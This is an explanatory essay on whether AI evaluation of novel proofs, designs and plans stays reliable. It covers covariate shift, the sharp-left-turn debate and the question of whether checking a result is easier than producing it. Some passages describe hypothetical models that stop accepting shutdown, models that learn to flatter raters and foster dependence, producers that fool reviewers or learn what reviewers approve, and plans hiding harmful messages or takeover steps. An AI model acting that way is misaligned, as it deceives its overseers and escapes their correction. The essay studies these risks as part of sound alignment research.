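# Judging New Proofs, Designs and Plans by Familiar Standards: Does an AI System's Evaluation Stay Reliable When Its Outputs Are Unprecedented?

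## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce proofs, engineering designs and strategies unlike anything in their training data. People who want to use these outputs need to know how far to trust evaluations of them, which often also come from an AI system, sometimes the same one that produced the output. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, expect these evaluations to stay reliable. They reason that correctness, success at a stated goal and human welfare appear throughout the training data, so a system that has learned these standards can still apply them to unprecedented outputs.

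Mathematics gives the clearest example. Suppose a language model writes a proof by a method that no mathematician has used, then checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. This kind of check is familiar, because textbooks, lecture notes and online forums are full of people asking whether a step follows and explaining why it does or doesn't. A model that learned the check from those sources can apply it to a proof that resembles none of them. That doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and most of the difficulty is in getting one.

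The claim is that an evaluator stays reliable on off-distribution artifacts as long as the criterion is familiar. An artifact is anything a system produces that can be right or wrong, or good or bad, such as a proof, program, design, plan, or strategy. A criterion is the standard for judging it, such as correctness, fit to the stated goal, or effect on human welfare. An evaluator is whatever applies the criterion, which may be a person, a proof checker, a separate model, or the model that produced the artifact. An artifact is on-distribution if it resembles the examples in a system's training data, and off-distribution if it does not.

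### One familiar input out of two

An evaluation takes two inputs, an artifact and a criterion, and produces a verdict. Using a familiar criterion does not make an unprecedented artifact any more familiar.

If the criterion stays fixed at "every step follows", E becomes a function of the artifact alone, f. Training gives the evaluator only a finite sample of artifacts with their verdicts, from which it learns an approximation, g, that agrees with f on similar artifacts. Many different approximations would do that. One tracks whether each line entails the next. Another tracks whether the text reads like a published proof, and it will usually give the same verdict because most published proofs are correct. The two can give different verdicts on a proof that uses a method not used before, and the fact that "does every step follow?" is an old question doesn't show which one the evaluator has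 learned.

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift: the inputs change while the right verdict for each input stays the same. With x for the artifact and y for the verdict, *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) gives the definition in two lines:

P_train(x, y) = P_train(x) · P(y | x)

P_test(x, y) = P_test(x) · P(y | x)

The last factor, the chance of a verdict given the artifact, is the same in both, so only the distribution of artifacts differs. That alone removes the usual statistical guarantee that if a predictor of limited complexity does well on its training data, it will also do well on later data.

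The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using only photographs and is then tested only on cartoons. The program may fail on the cartoons, even though the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat". The textbook treats covariate shift as the natural assumption where the input causes the label. Proofs fit that description well, because the lines of a proof determine whether it is valid, regardless of who reads it.

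The 2023 thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* explains why a model can fail in a new domain even when the right answers haven't changed. It distinguishes features with a stable link to the label from features that merely happened to correlate with the label in the training data, a link that breaks in a new domain. In a proof, the logical relations between lines are stable features, while notation, length, an assured tone and the appearance of well-known lemmas are incidental. A model that relies on tone and notation will appear to judge proofs very well until they stop resembling the ones it learned from.

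The thesis also describes two other kinds of change. In label shift, the proportion of each verdict changes. An evaluator trained on textbooks, where nearly every proof is right, may well encounter this when it judges a model's first drafts. In concept shift, the relationship between input and label changes, so the same artifact would deserve a different verdict.

Saying that the standard has not changed amounts to saying that P(y | x) stays fixed. But that is one half of the definition of covariate shift, a common cause of errors in learned models. The optimistic claim therefore needs a further premise, that the evaluator's verdict depends only on the features that matter. For some evaluators, this premise holds by construction. In Lean, a formal language for writing proofs, a small program verifies every step. It checks only whether the steps obey the rules, so it remains reliable when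 the method is new. A neural network that learned its standard from examples has no such guarantee, and only tests can show how far the premise holds for it.

### Four questions inside the claim

"Reliable judgment" is too coarse a phrase for what is in dispute. It covers four questions, and an evaluator can do well on one while failing another:

- Does the evaluator know the criterion?
- Can it apply the criterion to this particular artifact?
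- Does the criterion give a determinate verdict here?
- Does the verdict guide what the system then does?

People easily underrate the gap between knowing a criterion and applying it. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, a 2023 debate with the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope, Shapira imagined a future model that presents a string of DNA for a person to approve or reject. The person sees nothing wrong and approves it. The string goes into an organism, which spreads through the population and seems harmless until, two days later, everybody dies. The person knew that killing everybody is bad but had no way to work out that the string would lead to those deaths.

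Determinacy is a different worry, since an option may be so strange that there is no settled answer to whether "harm" or "welfare" applies to it, however much the evaluator knows about its effects. A system can also reach the correct verdict and then act against it, much as people do. The essay *Value generalisation theory of change* classes most failures of AI alignment as failures of value generalisation, meaning failures to carry values over to new situations. The label fits, but a system can fail to carry a value over in any of these four ways, and the remedies differ. For example, a better proof checker helps with application but doesn't help if the system ignores the result.

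### The dispute over evolution

The claim comes from an argument about human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and his colleague Nate Soares hold that an AI system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. Once a system becomes good at thinking, its competence will carry over to unfamiliar situations but its good behaviour will not. Their main example is natural selection, which shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an organism and its relatives in passing on their genes. The resulting brains were capable of Moon landings, though they had never been selected for that. People also kept the desire for sex that had once served fitness, but they invented condoms and used them to avoid reproducing.

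The example rests on an argument about feedback, which Yudkowsky sets out in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a wrong goal that matches the training signal on every test case but departs from it elsewhere, because many different goals are perfectly coherent. He adds that a relatively simple structure explains why intelligence works at all, so training tends to find it, but that alignment has no equally simple core for training to find.

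*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) describes good thinking as an attractor, a well that systems slide into from many training scenarios because the same lessons about accuracy and planning can be learned in all of them. Systems in the well can still differ in one respect, which is what they are trying to achieve. Soares calls the slide the "sharp left turn". He illustrates it with an imaginary company whose models follow objectives described in English, accept shutdown, and answer moral dilemmas as correctly as any other question. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the models' abilities increase suddenly, and their acceptance of shutdown breaks down while their abilities keep improving.

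Soares expects models to learn correct answers to moral questions, and he said in advance that he would count this as little evidence either way about the difficulty of alignment. He hardly differs from the optimists on whether the evaluator knows the criterion, but he worries about what the system will be trying to do.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, also openly concedes that the main obstacle is not models' confusion about what their supervisors want. Its central contrast is between two small training faults. In one, a model learns to expect answers to logarithm problems to begin with the digit 2. Eventually some code fails to compile, or a simulated bridge behaves wrongly in a storm, and the model tracks down the error because it gets in the way of whatever the model wants. In the other, training meant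 to instil niceness also rewards flattering the rater, and the model comes to value seeming nice and making people depend on it. The model may notice this about itself, but whether it tries to change depends on what it currently values, because no practical failure shows it that the value was a mistake.

One objection is that training can correct a model's preferences as well as its beliefs. In the discussion under Ramana Kumar's *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), which collects arguments on both sides, one commenter argued that developers also train models on data about what people prefer, and that this pressure seems as strong as the pressure toward true beliefs. The reply was that the correction comes from the training signal, which is only a proxy for what people want, so a model can also raise its ratings by fooling the raters. Another participant thought this concern was overstated,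 arguing that people are inconsistent mostly in borderline cases and will say quite reliably that they don't want to die, provided they understand the main considerations about the plan they are judging.

Human ratings are probably a decent guide to the quality of familiar artifacts, and preference data push an AI system's evaluation in roughly the right direction there. But a person who rates an unprecedented artifact is also working outside their experience, and Yudkowsky argues that people cannot follow all the consequences of plans that rest on facts they do not know. Preference data can therefore correct the system's evaluation only as far as the raters are competent to judge.

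In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the analogy because evolution combined two learning processes of very unequal strength. Brains learned quickly during each lifetime, but death erased nearly everything they had learned, and only slow genetic changes carried over. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. When culture began to pass on even a ten-thousandth of that learning, by his calculation, knowledge started to accumulate around 100,000 times faster. He attributes the human leap to the removal of this bottleneck, and argues that no comparable leap will occur in AI because no sane developer would build a system with the same bottleneck.

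He also denies that human history shows a trained system going wrong in a new environment. In his view, ancient and modern people are separate training runs. A child who grows up with ice cream learns from it, and the same learning process produces a different adult in different surroundings. If he is right, the story of fitness and condoms is not an example of covariate shift, which requires a single trained evaluator to receive new inputs.

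Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objected that we can still cite a historical case even if we can explain it, and that a rule against doing so would exclude most arguments from comparison. He has a point that Pope's conclusion is too sweeping, but Pope's account of the mechanism does weaken the inference from the speed of human progress to the speed of AI progress. It does much less to weaken the argument that feedback exposes a false belief about a bridge in a way that it doesn't expose a bad aim, because that argument doesn't depend on evolution. The dispute over method has continued. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book from that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for offering vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies instead of evidence.

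Pope forecasts that alignment will generalise "pretty well". He lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. He compares them with eleven recent advances in capability and expects no catastrophic interference between any pair. He is more worried about sudden progress from systems that refine their own training data, because the feedback loops could move a model away from values people would accept. A model that judges its own new artifacts and then learns from the ones it approves is in this kind of loop.

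In the debate with Shapira, Pope gave a further reason for confidence. He argued that a system's competence stays close to its data, and that data that can teach a system to tell good bioengineering from bad must carry labels that people can at least partly interpret. Competence should therefore not get far ahead of the feedback people can give. On this argument, artifacts will not become as novel as the pessimists imagine. This defence is different from the claim that judgment stays reliable when artifacts are novel, and it helps little if they do become that novel.

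### The reverse conclusion

Beren Millidge went further in 2024 and reversed the pessimists' slogan, arguing that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. His argument began with a passing conjecture, in a technical paper on RLHF, that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it scores. A reward model learns from human or AI preferences to score another model's outputs, so it is an evaluator in the sense used here. Millidge gave five reasons to think the conjecture is true in general.

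He begins with engineering practice. Reward models are often small and easy to train, sometimes just a single linear layer on top of a large language model, and language models already judge whether everyday situations are ethical about as well as humans do, or at least not obviously worse. This is good evidence that models know the criterion, but weaker evidence that they can apply it to unfamiliar artifacts. The added layer can be small because the large model beneath it already represents the input. If that model represents a strange design incorrectly, the layer's score will be based on the incorrect representation.

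One of his reasons is that an evaluator in doubt can assume the worst and lose little, whereas a system trying to get something done has to handle its uncertainty in just the right way. Another is that checking a result is often easier than producing it, as the theory of computation suggests for proofs.

The remaining two arguments come from observing people. Millidge argues that human troubles mostly arise because people do not know what they want or cannot bring it about, and seldom because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. Critics outnumber people who can build things. Children also know what they want, and can tell when events have gone against them, long before they can do much about it, even in unfamiliar situations.

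There is some truth to this, but the evidence comes mainly from situations that people can see in front of them. A child can tell that a medicine tastes bad, but whether to take it is harder to judge. Even adults with every advantage misjudge policies whose effects are further off. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who has reviewed the dispute, gives the example of research on dangerous viruses, which governments often fund even though, in his opinion, the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs the benefits. If he is right about the risk, this is a failure of judgment, since nobody involved is trying to stop the work and finding it technically too difficult.

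Millidge's conclusion is also more limited than his slogan. He grants that developers still have to decide whose values to instil and how, and that a model which optimises directly against a reward model may find the reward model's weak points. He thinks it unlikely that AI systems will fail to understand human values as they grow more capable. Soares would agree with much of that, though the opposing slogans "capabilities generalise further" and "alignment generalises further" obscure the agreement. They disagree about whether this understanding will guide the system's behaviour.

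Byrnes's (2025) review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues on the optimists' behalf that people can have preferences about things nobody yet knows how to make. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. If people can pass on preferences to an AI system at all, they can pass on preferences about things beyond anyone's present abilities, and a system that is unsure can hold back or ask.

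The point is sound as far as it goes, and it answers anyone who supposes that a new capability must come without values. But the person in the example is judging a "super-plague", a word that already includes the consequences. Shapira's imagined rater has the same preference but receives an unlabeled string of DNA. To condemn it, the rater would first have to work out what it does, which requires biology, the part that was supposed to be harder than judging. So the example shows that a preference can apply to an unprecedented outcome once somebody has described the outcome correctly. Most artifacts worth worrying about, such as plans, designs and programs, come without that description. Proofs are unusual because everything that bears on their validity is on the page.

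In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that people's values shape which plans come to mind and also let people rank those plans. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that would also get her body out. Much of what keeps human plans acceptable happens when people think of them, before any explicit judgment. To the extent that a system finds plans no person would think of, it loses this safeguard, and the evaluator has to reject the bad ones that human values would have kept from coming to mind.

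### When the system keeps inventing

Byrnes's own answer to the optimists starts with how knowledge grows. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data. He breaks this kind of progress into three ingredients: generating variations or ideas, selecting the ones that work, and building further ideas on those. Evolution, science and technology all have these three ingredients.

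Selection is the ingredient that concerns evaluation. Byrnes quotes Pope's view that a system can teach itself in a given field only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones, a difference now often called the generation-verification gap. Byrnes agrees but thinks Pope has left out discernment. The chess program AlphaZero had a built-in simulator that settled every game, and AI systems that write formal proofs have Lean. Human mathematicians built their subject with neither. They relied on discernment, Byrnes's term for a sense of whether ideas are plausible and coherent, and it improved with practice even though no outside authority marked their answers. Discernment matters because moral philosophy, military strategy, law and business management have no equivalent of Lean.

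At the start of 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have the full combination to any significant degree. They could notice that an idea made no sense, but the correction lasted only for that conversation, whereas a person drops the idea for good and the next edition of the textbook leaves it out. That assessment is now dated, at least for mathematics, where AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. His argument about what would follow from the full combination does not depend on what models could do at the time.

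Byrnes argues that a system that generates, selects and accumulates keeps enlarging its own set of options, and so changes the distribution of artifacts that its evaluator has to judge. He calls this a self-generated distribution shift. In the textbook case of covariate shift, the inputs change once, for example from photographs to cartoons, and somebody can collect labelled cartoons and retrain. In his scenario, each round of invention is the starting point for the next, and the concepts that the system uses to describe its options change too.

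He illustrates this with a story. A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago, wanting them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a taste for sweet food, an aversion to injury and other sensible drives, tests them in the Africa of the time, finds that they behave as intended, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. The drives still work, but humans have built a world in which those drives no longer produce the results she expected. Because Ev is a designer who tests her product, the story avoids some of Pope's objections to evolution as a model of AI development. It also shows the limits of a successful test, since people who wanted fitness and people who merely wanted sweet food and sex would have behaved alike in the original surroundings.

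Ev's humans worked from crude instincts, and one reader replied under Byrnes's review that language models receive a far more detailed specification: case law, thousands of books of philosophy, and millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions attached. Another argued that values framed as concepts should carry over to new situations better than drives tied to sensations such as sweetness. These are probably the best replies, and they make it more likely that the evaluator has learned the features that matter. Byrnes allows that developers may do better than Ev, for example by using tools that inspect a model's internal workings to make a chosen concept its explicit goal. But he doubts that any learned concept will hold through unlimited rounds of invention, for which he sees no historical precedent. He leans pessimistic, though tentatively.

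The optimists fell back on the argument that an unsure system can ask a person. Byrnes accepts that this works well with current models, because people take part in nearly every step. When a discovery opens up new options, they can reconsider what they want and say so. He expects this involvement to end once systems can run the whole cycle without help. People would then have to judge artifacts that depend on a long series of earlier inventions, none of which they had followed.

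## Is checking a result easier than producing it?

How much trouble that would cause depends on how much easier it is to check an invention than to come up with it. Millidge is one of many who think the difference is large. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but seeing whether it works is quick. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives the example of a party guest who would have to walk round the whole room to find out whether they know anybody. If the host suggests that they know Rose, next to the dessert tray, they can check with one glance.

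Checking happens to be easy in all of these cases. Complexity theory, the study of how much work computational problems take, helps show how far this generalises.

### A small search and its check

The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. If the list is 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66 and the target is 112, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible selections, including the empty one, because each number is either in or out. Someone who tries the single numbers, then the pairs, then the triples, in order, fails 32 times before reaching 23, 31 and 58. Someone who is given those three numbers can check them with two additions and a comparison.

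Each extra number doubles the possible selections. With 60 numbers there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 36 years to get through them, while checking a proposed selection would still take at most 59 additions. One faster method splits the list in half, works out about a billion sums for each half, and looks for one from each that together add up to the target. But with 120 numbers, each half has 60, so this method needs about 10¹⁸ sums for each half.

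Complexity theorists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a fast method can check:

x is a "yes" case ⇔ there is a short w for which V(x, w) accepts

In the example, x is the list with its target, w is the proposed selection, and V adds up the selected numbers. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore w and solve the problem directly. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true, meaning that every problem with a fast check also has a fast solution. Subset sum is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others.

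Most researchers think that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96% in late November. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard NP problem takes exponential time. He raised it by a point when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. So 64 selections, or 10¹⁸, measure the work required by one way of searching, and a much better way may exist.

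*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, explains why it is so hard to prove that P ≠ NP. A fast method might find a large group of mutual acquaintances in a network without searching, by computing some numbers from the table of who knows whom and reading the answer off a strange pattern in them. A proof has to exclude every such method, including those nobody has thought of.

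The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), reported on an OpenAI model's eight-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, a question that number theorists had failed to settle for decades. Ben Green of Oxford then cut the proof to five pages, which an expert can read in a few hours. Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, said that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P ≠ NP. The proof illustrates how much harder finding a result can be than checking it, but it is weak evidence for P ≠ NP, which concerns how the work grows across all the inputs to a problem. It also shows that the gap depends on who is searching. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, joked that many unsolved problems had turned out to be obvious relative to AI.

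A good checker can also make production easier. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that access to a verifier can make an intractable generation problem tractable, even in very simple settings. Their verifier determines whether an unfinished text has any continuation that would satisfy the constraints. Such a verifier would reduce the subset-sum search to six questions, starting with whether a solution can include 14 (no), then whether it can include 23 (yes), and so on down the list. But answering those questions is the hard part of the problem. Membership in NP guarantees only a far weaker check, which here means adding up a finished selection.

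### A sample of problems with easy checks

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the intuition comes from a selected sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he notes that a problem counts as NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so people who think about P versus NP spend their time on such problems. They can conclude only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim".

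His counterexample is about programs that halt, or eventually stop. Producing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "doesn't halt". When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

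Running the program reveals whether it stops only if it does stop. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

Several readers thought the comparison was unfair. One objected that "generate" had changed its meaning, because the solver in subset sum is given the list, whereas the producer in the halting example is free to choose the program. That is correct, but it makes the example more relevant to AI systems. When a user asks for a program or a plan, the system picks one from a vast range of possibilities, and the user has to judge it.

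Another reader replied that the producer in Wentworth's example had left out the evidence. If the program came with a proof that it halts, the checker could read the proof, and could refuse any program whose proof was too hard to follow. The same applies to a more ordinary problem from the discussion. Anyone can multiply two primes, such as 101 × 103 = 10,403. To check whether 10,403 is a product of two primes, someone given only that number has to look for a factor, and dividing by each prime in turn finds one on the 26th attempt. No publicly known method does this quickly on ordinary computers for numbers hundreds of digits long. If the producer supplies the two factors, the check is easy. Much of the difficulty of checking therefore depends on what the producer provides.

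A more technical comment concerned proof systems, which are rules for what counts as evidence and how to check it. The commenter granted that producing evidence can be easier than checking it if the system is fixed. But P and NP classify problems, and the checker may use any valid system for a given problem. Suppose a method A finds evidence whenever there is some and otherwise reports that there is none. The checker can then adopt a new system in which the evidence is a blank page and the check is to run A. Checking then takes exactly as much work as solving, so a checker who is free to choose the system never has to do more work than a solver.

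The argument is sound, but it only helps a checker who has A and trusts it. Whoever wrote the one-line program knows how to write one program that halts, which doesn't give them a method for deciding whether other people's programs halt. If A is an AI system whose judgment is in doubt, running it again adds very little assurance.

### Wentworth and Christiano

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Wentworth that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from daily life and has little to do with complexity theory. He noted that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought the halting problem was an elaborate version of a mundane one. If he is asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, he can make one of twelve inches. If someone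 brings him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he would need precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to judge it, but he can just ask for a taller one. Likewise, if he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he can tell the programmer to try again.

Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the problem, because a checker has to work on every input it might receive, and an adversary will look for one that fools it. The adversary will submit something that looks fine rather than visibly borderline, so the reviewer sees no reason to reject it. He also doubted everyday examples such as reviewing, which he said is easier than writing only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If a missed error meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review.

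Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud was enough for delegating work to AI.

Whether that is enough depends on what the check is for. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each bad artifact, independently of the others. Given ten bad artifacts, the reviewer will catch at least one about 97% of the time, which is enough to discover that a supplier is dishonest. The chance of catching all ten is about six in a million. Christiano's standard therefore suits work where mistakes are recoverable and a producer caught cheating loses the job, but not work where a single accepted artifact can do irreparable harm.

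Christiano's best point was that a criticism is easier to check than to find. Finding a security hole is very hard because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one weakness, while a defender has to cover the whole program. Once somebody has found the hole, though, others can usually confirm it without much effort. The alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code, but can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real if a second model points to it. Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after it has been pointed out.

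Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of examples proves little. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure code and at juries, whose unreliability he took as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a flaw in another's argument. But juries are poor evidence for this because courts may explain the criteria badly and jurors may ignore them, as another reader noted.

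Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once told where to look. He added that some flaws take longer to confirm than others, so one can look for some that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred. If nobody can follow Alice's explanation of a vulnerability, she can prove it exists by attacking the system. For software, this seems to answer Wentworth's worry about unnoticed counterexamples, because a working attack doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

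### One solution, or no flaw anywhere

Another participant asked Christiano whether code is safe once an AI critic has repeatedly reported problems, people have fixed them, and the critic reports nothing more. The ease of confirming a reported flaw doesn't help people check a report that there are none.

The subset-sum example has the same asymmetry. Change the target from 112 to 110, and no selection works. What could anyone write down to convince a sceptic of that? A selection that fails is no use, because 63 others might succeed. The plain method is to go through all of them. Some lists allow a short argument, for example if every number is even and the target is odd, but nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that works for every list, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one. The two claims have different logical forms:

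There is a solution: for some w, V(x, w) accepts.

There is no flaw: for every w, V(x, w) rejects.

One example is enough to prove that something exists or to refute a claim that it doesn't. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked evidence, as "yes" answers do in NP.

Security nearly always has the second form. Let x be a program and w something an attacker might type into it. V runs the program on w and accepts if the program reveals a secret. A 32-byte input has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷. One leak proves the program insecure, but a tester who tries a billion inputs without finding one has covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Safety has the same form when people want to know that a design never fails dangerously or that a plan has no disastrous side effect.

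One commenter gave the example of a plan that might contain a coded message capable of ending the world. If the plan contains no such message, nothing in it makes that easy to see. The commenter thought it might be even harder to judge whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world. They compared this to problems in PSPACE, a class that includes many questions about games with alternating moves. Showing that a chess player can force a win, for example, requires a good answer to every possible reply at every turn, not just one line of play that ends in checkmate.

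Engineers often avoid the problem by restricting what they accept. Many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because harmless and harmful code are hard to tell apart. They offer a simpler notation such as Markdown, which leaves much less to check. Christiano takes a similar approach to the question of whether a program halts. No method answers it for every program, but he would write one that obviously halts and send back any whose behaviour he couldn't work out.

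This is sensible, but it has a drawback when the artifacts are unprecedented. If a design resembles nothing the reviewer knows, its safety probably won't be obvious. A reviewer who returns every unclear design will seldom pass a bad one, but mostly because they refuse new ones. A proof checker such as Lean partly avoids this problem, but somebody still has to state what the proof should establish.

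### The contractor's code

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argued that most of the goods in his house, including his keyboard and refrigerator, are probably worse than they need to be in ways that buyers don't notice. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't affect sales. For the same reason, he expects alignment research to turn out badly if people delegate it to AI systems.

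In the discussion, Wentworth gave the example of someone building an app who hires a contractor to write part of it. The contractor returns a large chunk of C code, and the client needs to know whether it does what they want and is free of security holes. Formal verification software is meant to check both, but Wentworth said that writing the requirements in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, even when the client knows exactly what they want, which they often don't. He would also expect a security specialist to be suspicious of the assumptions behind the verification.

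AI has changed part of this since he wrote. New proofs in complexity theory now routinely come with versions in Lean, as Aaronson remarks, so people do much less of the formal work themselves. A client can have a machine write the proof and draft the requirements, but the client still has to decide whether those requirements describe the app they need.

Some readers added reasons why the client might be worse off than the contractor. A programmer can stick to techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to assess whatever techniques the programmer used. Another reader pointed out that a client with only a vague idea of the app may discuss it at length with the programmer, realise it isn't what they wanted, and still be unable to say what they do want.

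A more hopeful commenter replied that hard-to-check code either confuses the reviewer or, more dangerously, gets confidently approved by mistake. Confusion does little harm, because the reviewer can ask for an explanation or a simpler version. The commenter thought a good reviewer would rarely approve bad code by mistake, and that a system designed to tolerate errors could survive the few that got through. That is a reasonable expectation for ordinary contractors, but it is less reassuring if the producer is trying to get bad code approved, or has learned from many rounds of review what reviewers approve.

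Others said that Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is easy, when the claim at issue was that checking is easier than producing. Someone can tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one, even if it has faults they will never find. Hidden faults in a refrigerator are an argument against buying it only if the buyer could build a better one. One commenter suggested asking whether evaluating something takes less work than producing something equally complex. On that comparison, the optimists are probably right about a great deal of ordinary work.

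However, a check that takes a hundredth of the effort of production may still be more than any person can manage. Wentworth also said, in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that his argument doesn't need most properties to be hard to check. A single property that people can't verify is enough, in his view, to prevent them from handing over alignment work if their survival depends on that property. The remaining questions are whether such a property exists and whether people doing the work themselves could verify it any better.

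### What each standard asks of a checker

Of the three standards that the optimistic argument relies on, correctness is the easiest to check, at least for proofs. Each step needs only a limited check, and in a fully written-out proof the total work grows roughly with the number of steps, however unusual the method. Programs are harder to check because a correct program must give the right output for every input. A reader can establish this by proving it or, if the design is simple, by understanding how the program works, but passing tests only shows that the program worked on those tests.

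How hard it is to check whether a result meets a stated goal depends on the goal. Checking that numbers add up to 112 takes one sum. Wei's layperson can click around a website and see that the photos load, but this doesn't show whether a stranger can read private messages. If a goal includes "always", "never" or "secure", the checker has to rule out every flaw. Goals in everyday language also leave out most of what the person would object to, so a result can meet the stated goal and still be something they would have refused.

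Results can also be hard to check when the standard is human welfare. Wentworth asked how he could verify that a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't write a test for that, and he couldn't check a purported proof either, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to recognise a wrong assumption about them. A commenter replied that this has little to do with complexity classes. Anyone can describe a slow procedure that would eventually solve a hard counting problem, but nobody can describe any procedure for identifying the best refrigerator, so more computing power would not help.

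People can still quickly and correctly reject many harmful options, such as a chair with spikes or a plan that openly involves killing someone. Confirming that an option is safe is harder, because harm may come late and from an unexpected source. Wentworth describes desks and screens that gave him a sore neck hours later, and he had to work out the cause. Christiano's remedy, a critic who points out the flaw, also works less well here. Someone who doubts a reported security hole can watch the attack succeed on a copy of the program. But nobody can test an economic plan on a copy of a country, so a critic who warns that it will impoverish people in ten years can offer only a prediction, which the reviewer must also judge.

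## How well do models judge answers they could not have produced?

Complexity theory describes what a checker can do if it follows the right procedure without mistakes. A language model judges a proof by whatever procedure it has learned, and only experiments can show how good that procedure is. These experiments need answers already known to be right or wrong, so researchers mostly use competition mathematics, exam questions, puzzles and recorded facts.

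### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the generation-verification gap into a number. A model writes many answers to a question, a judge discards the ones it thinks are wrong, and the gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the judge (often the same model), and J is the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 30 are correct. The judge keeps 40 answers, 24 of which are correct. Accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, so the gap is 30 points. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room for improvement, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point. The model in this example could gain 70 points, so the relative gap is 30/70, or about 43%.

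The judge in this example passed 16 of the 70 wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate, the share of bad artifacts that an evaluator passes as good, was about 23%. The gap doesn't reveal this rate. A gap of zero may mean that the judge is useless, or that the writer is always right, or that the writer is always wrong and there are no good answers to keep. The gap can also shrink while models improve. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on one another's answers and reduced the average gap by 26–40% while the models' accuracy rose by two to four points.

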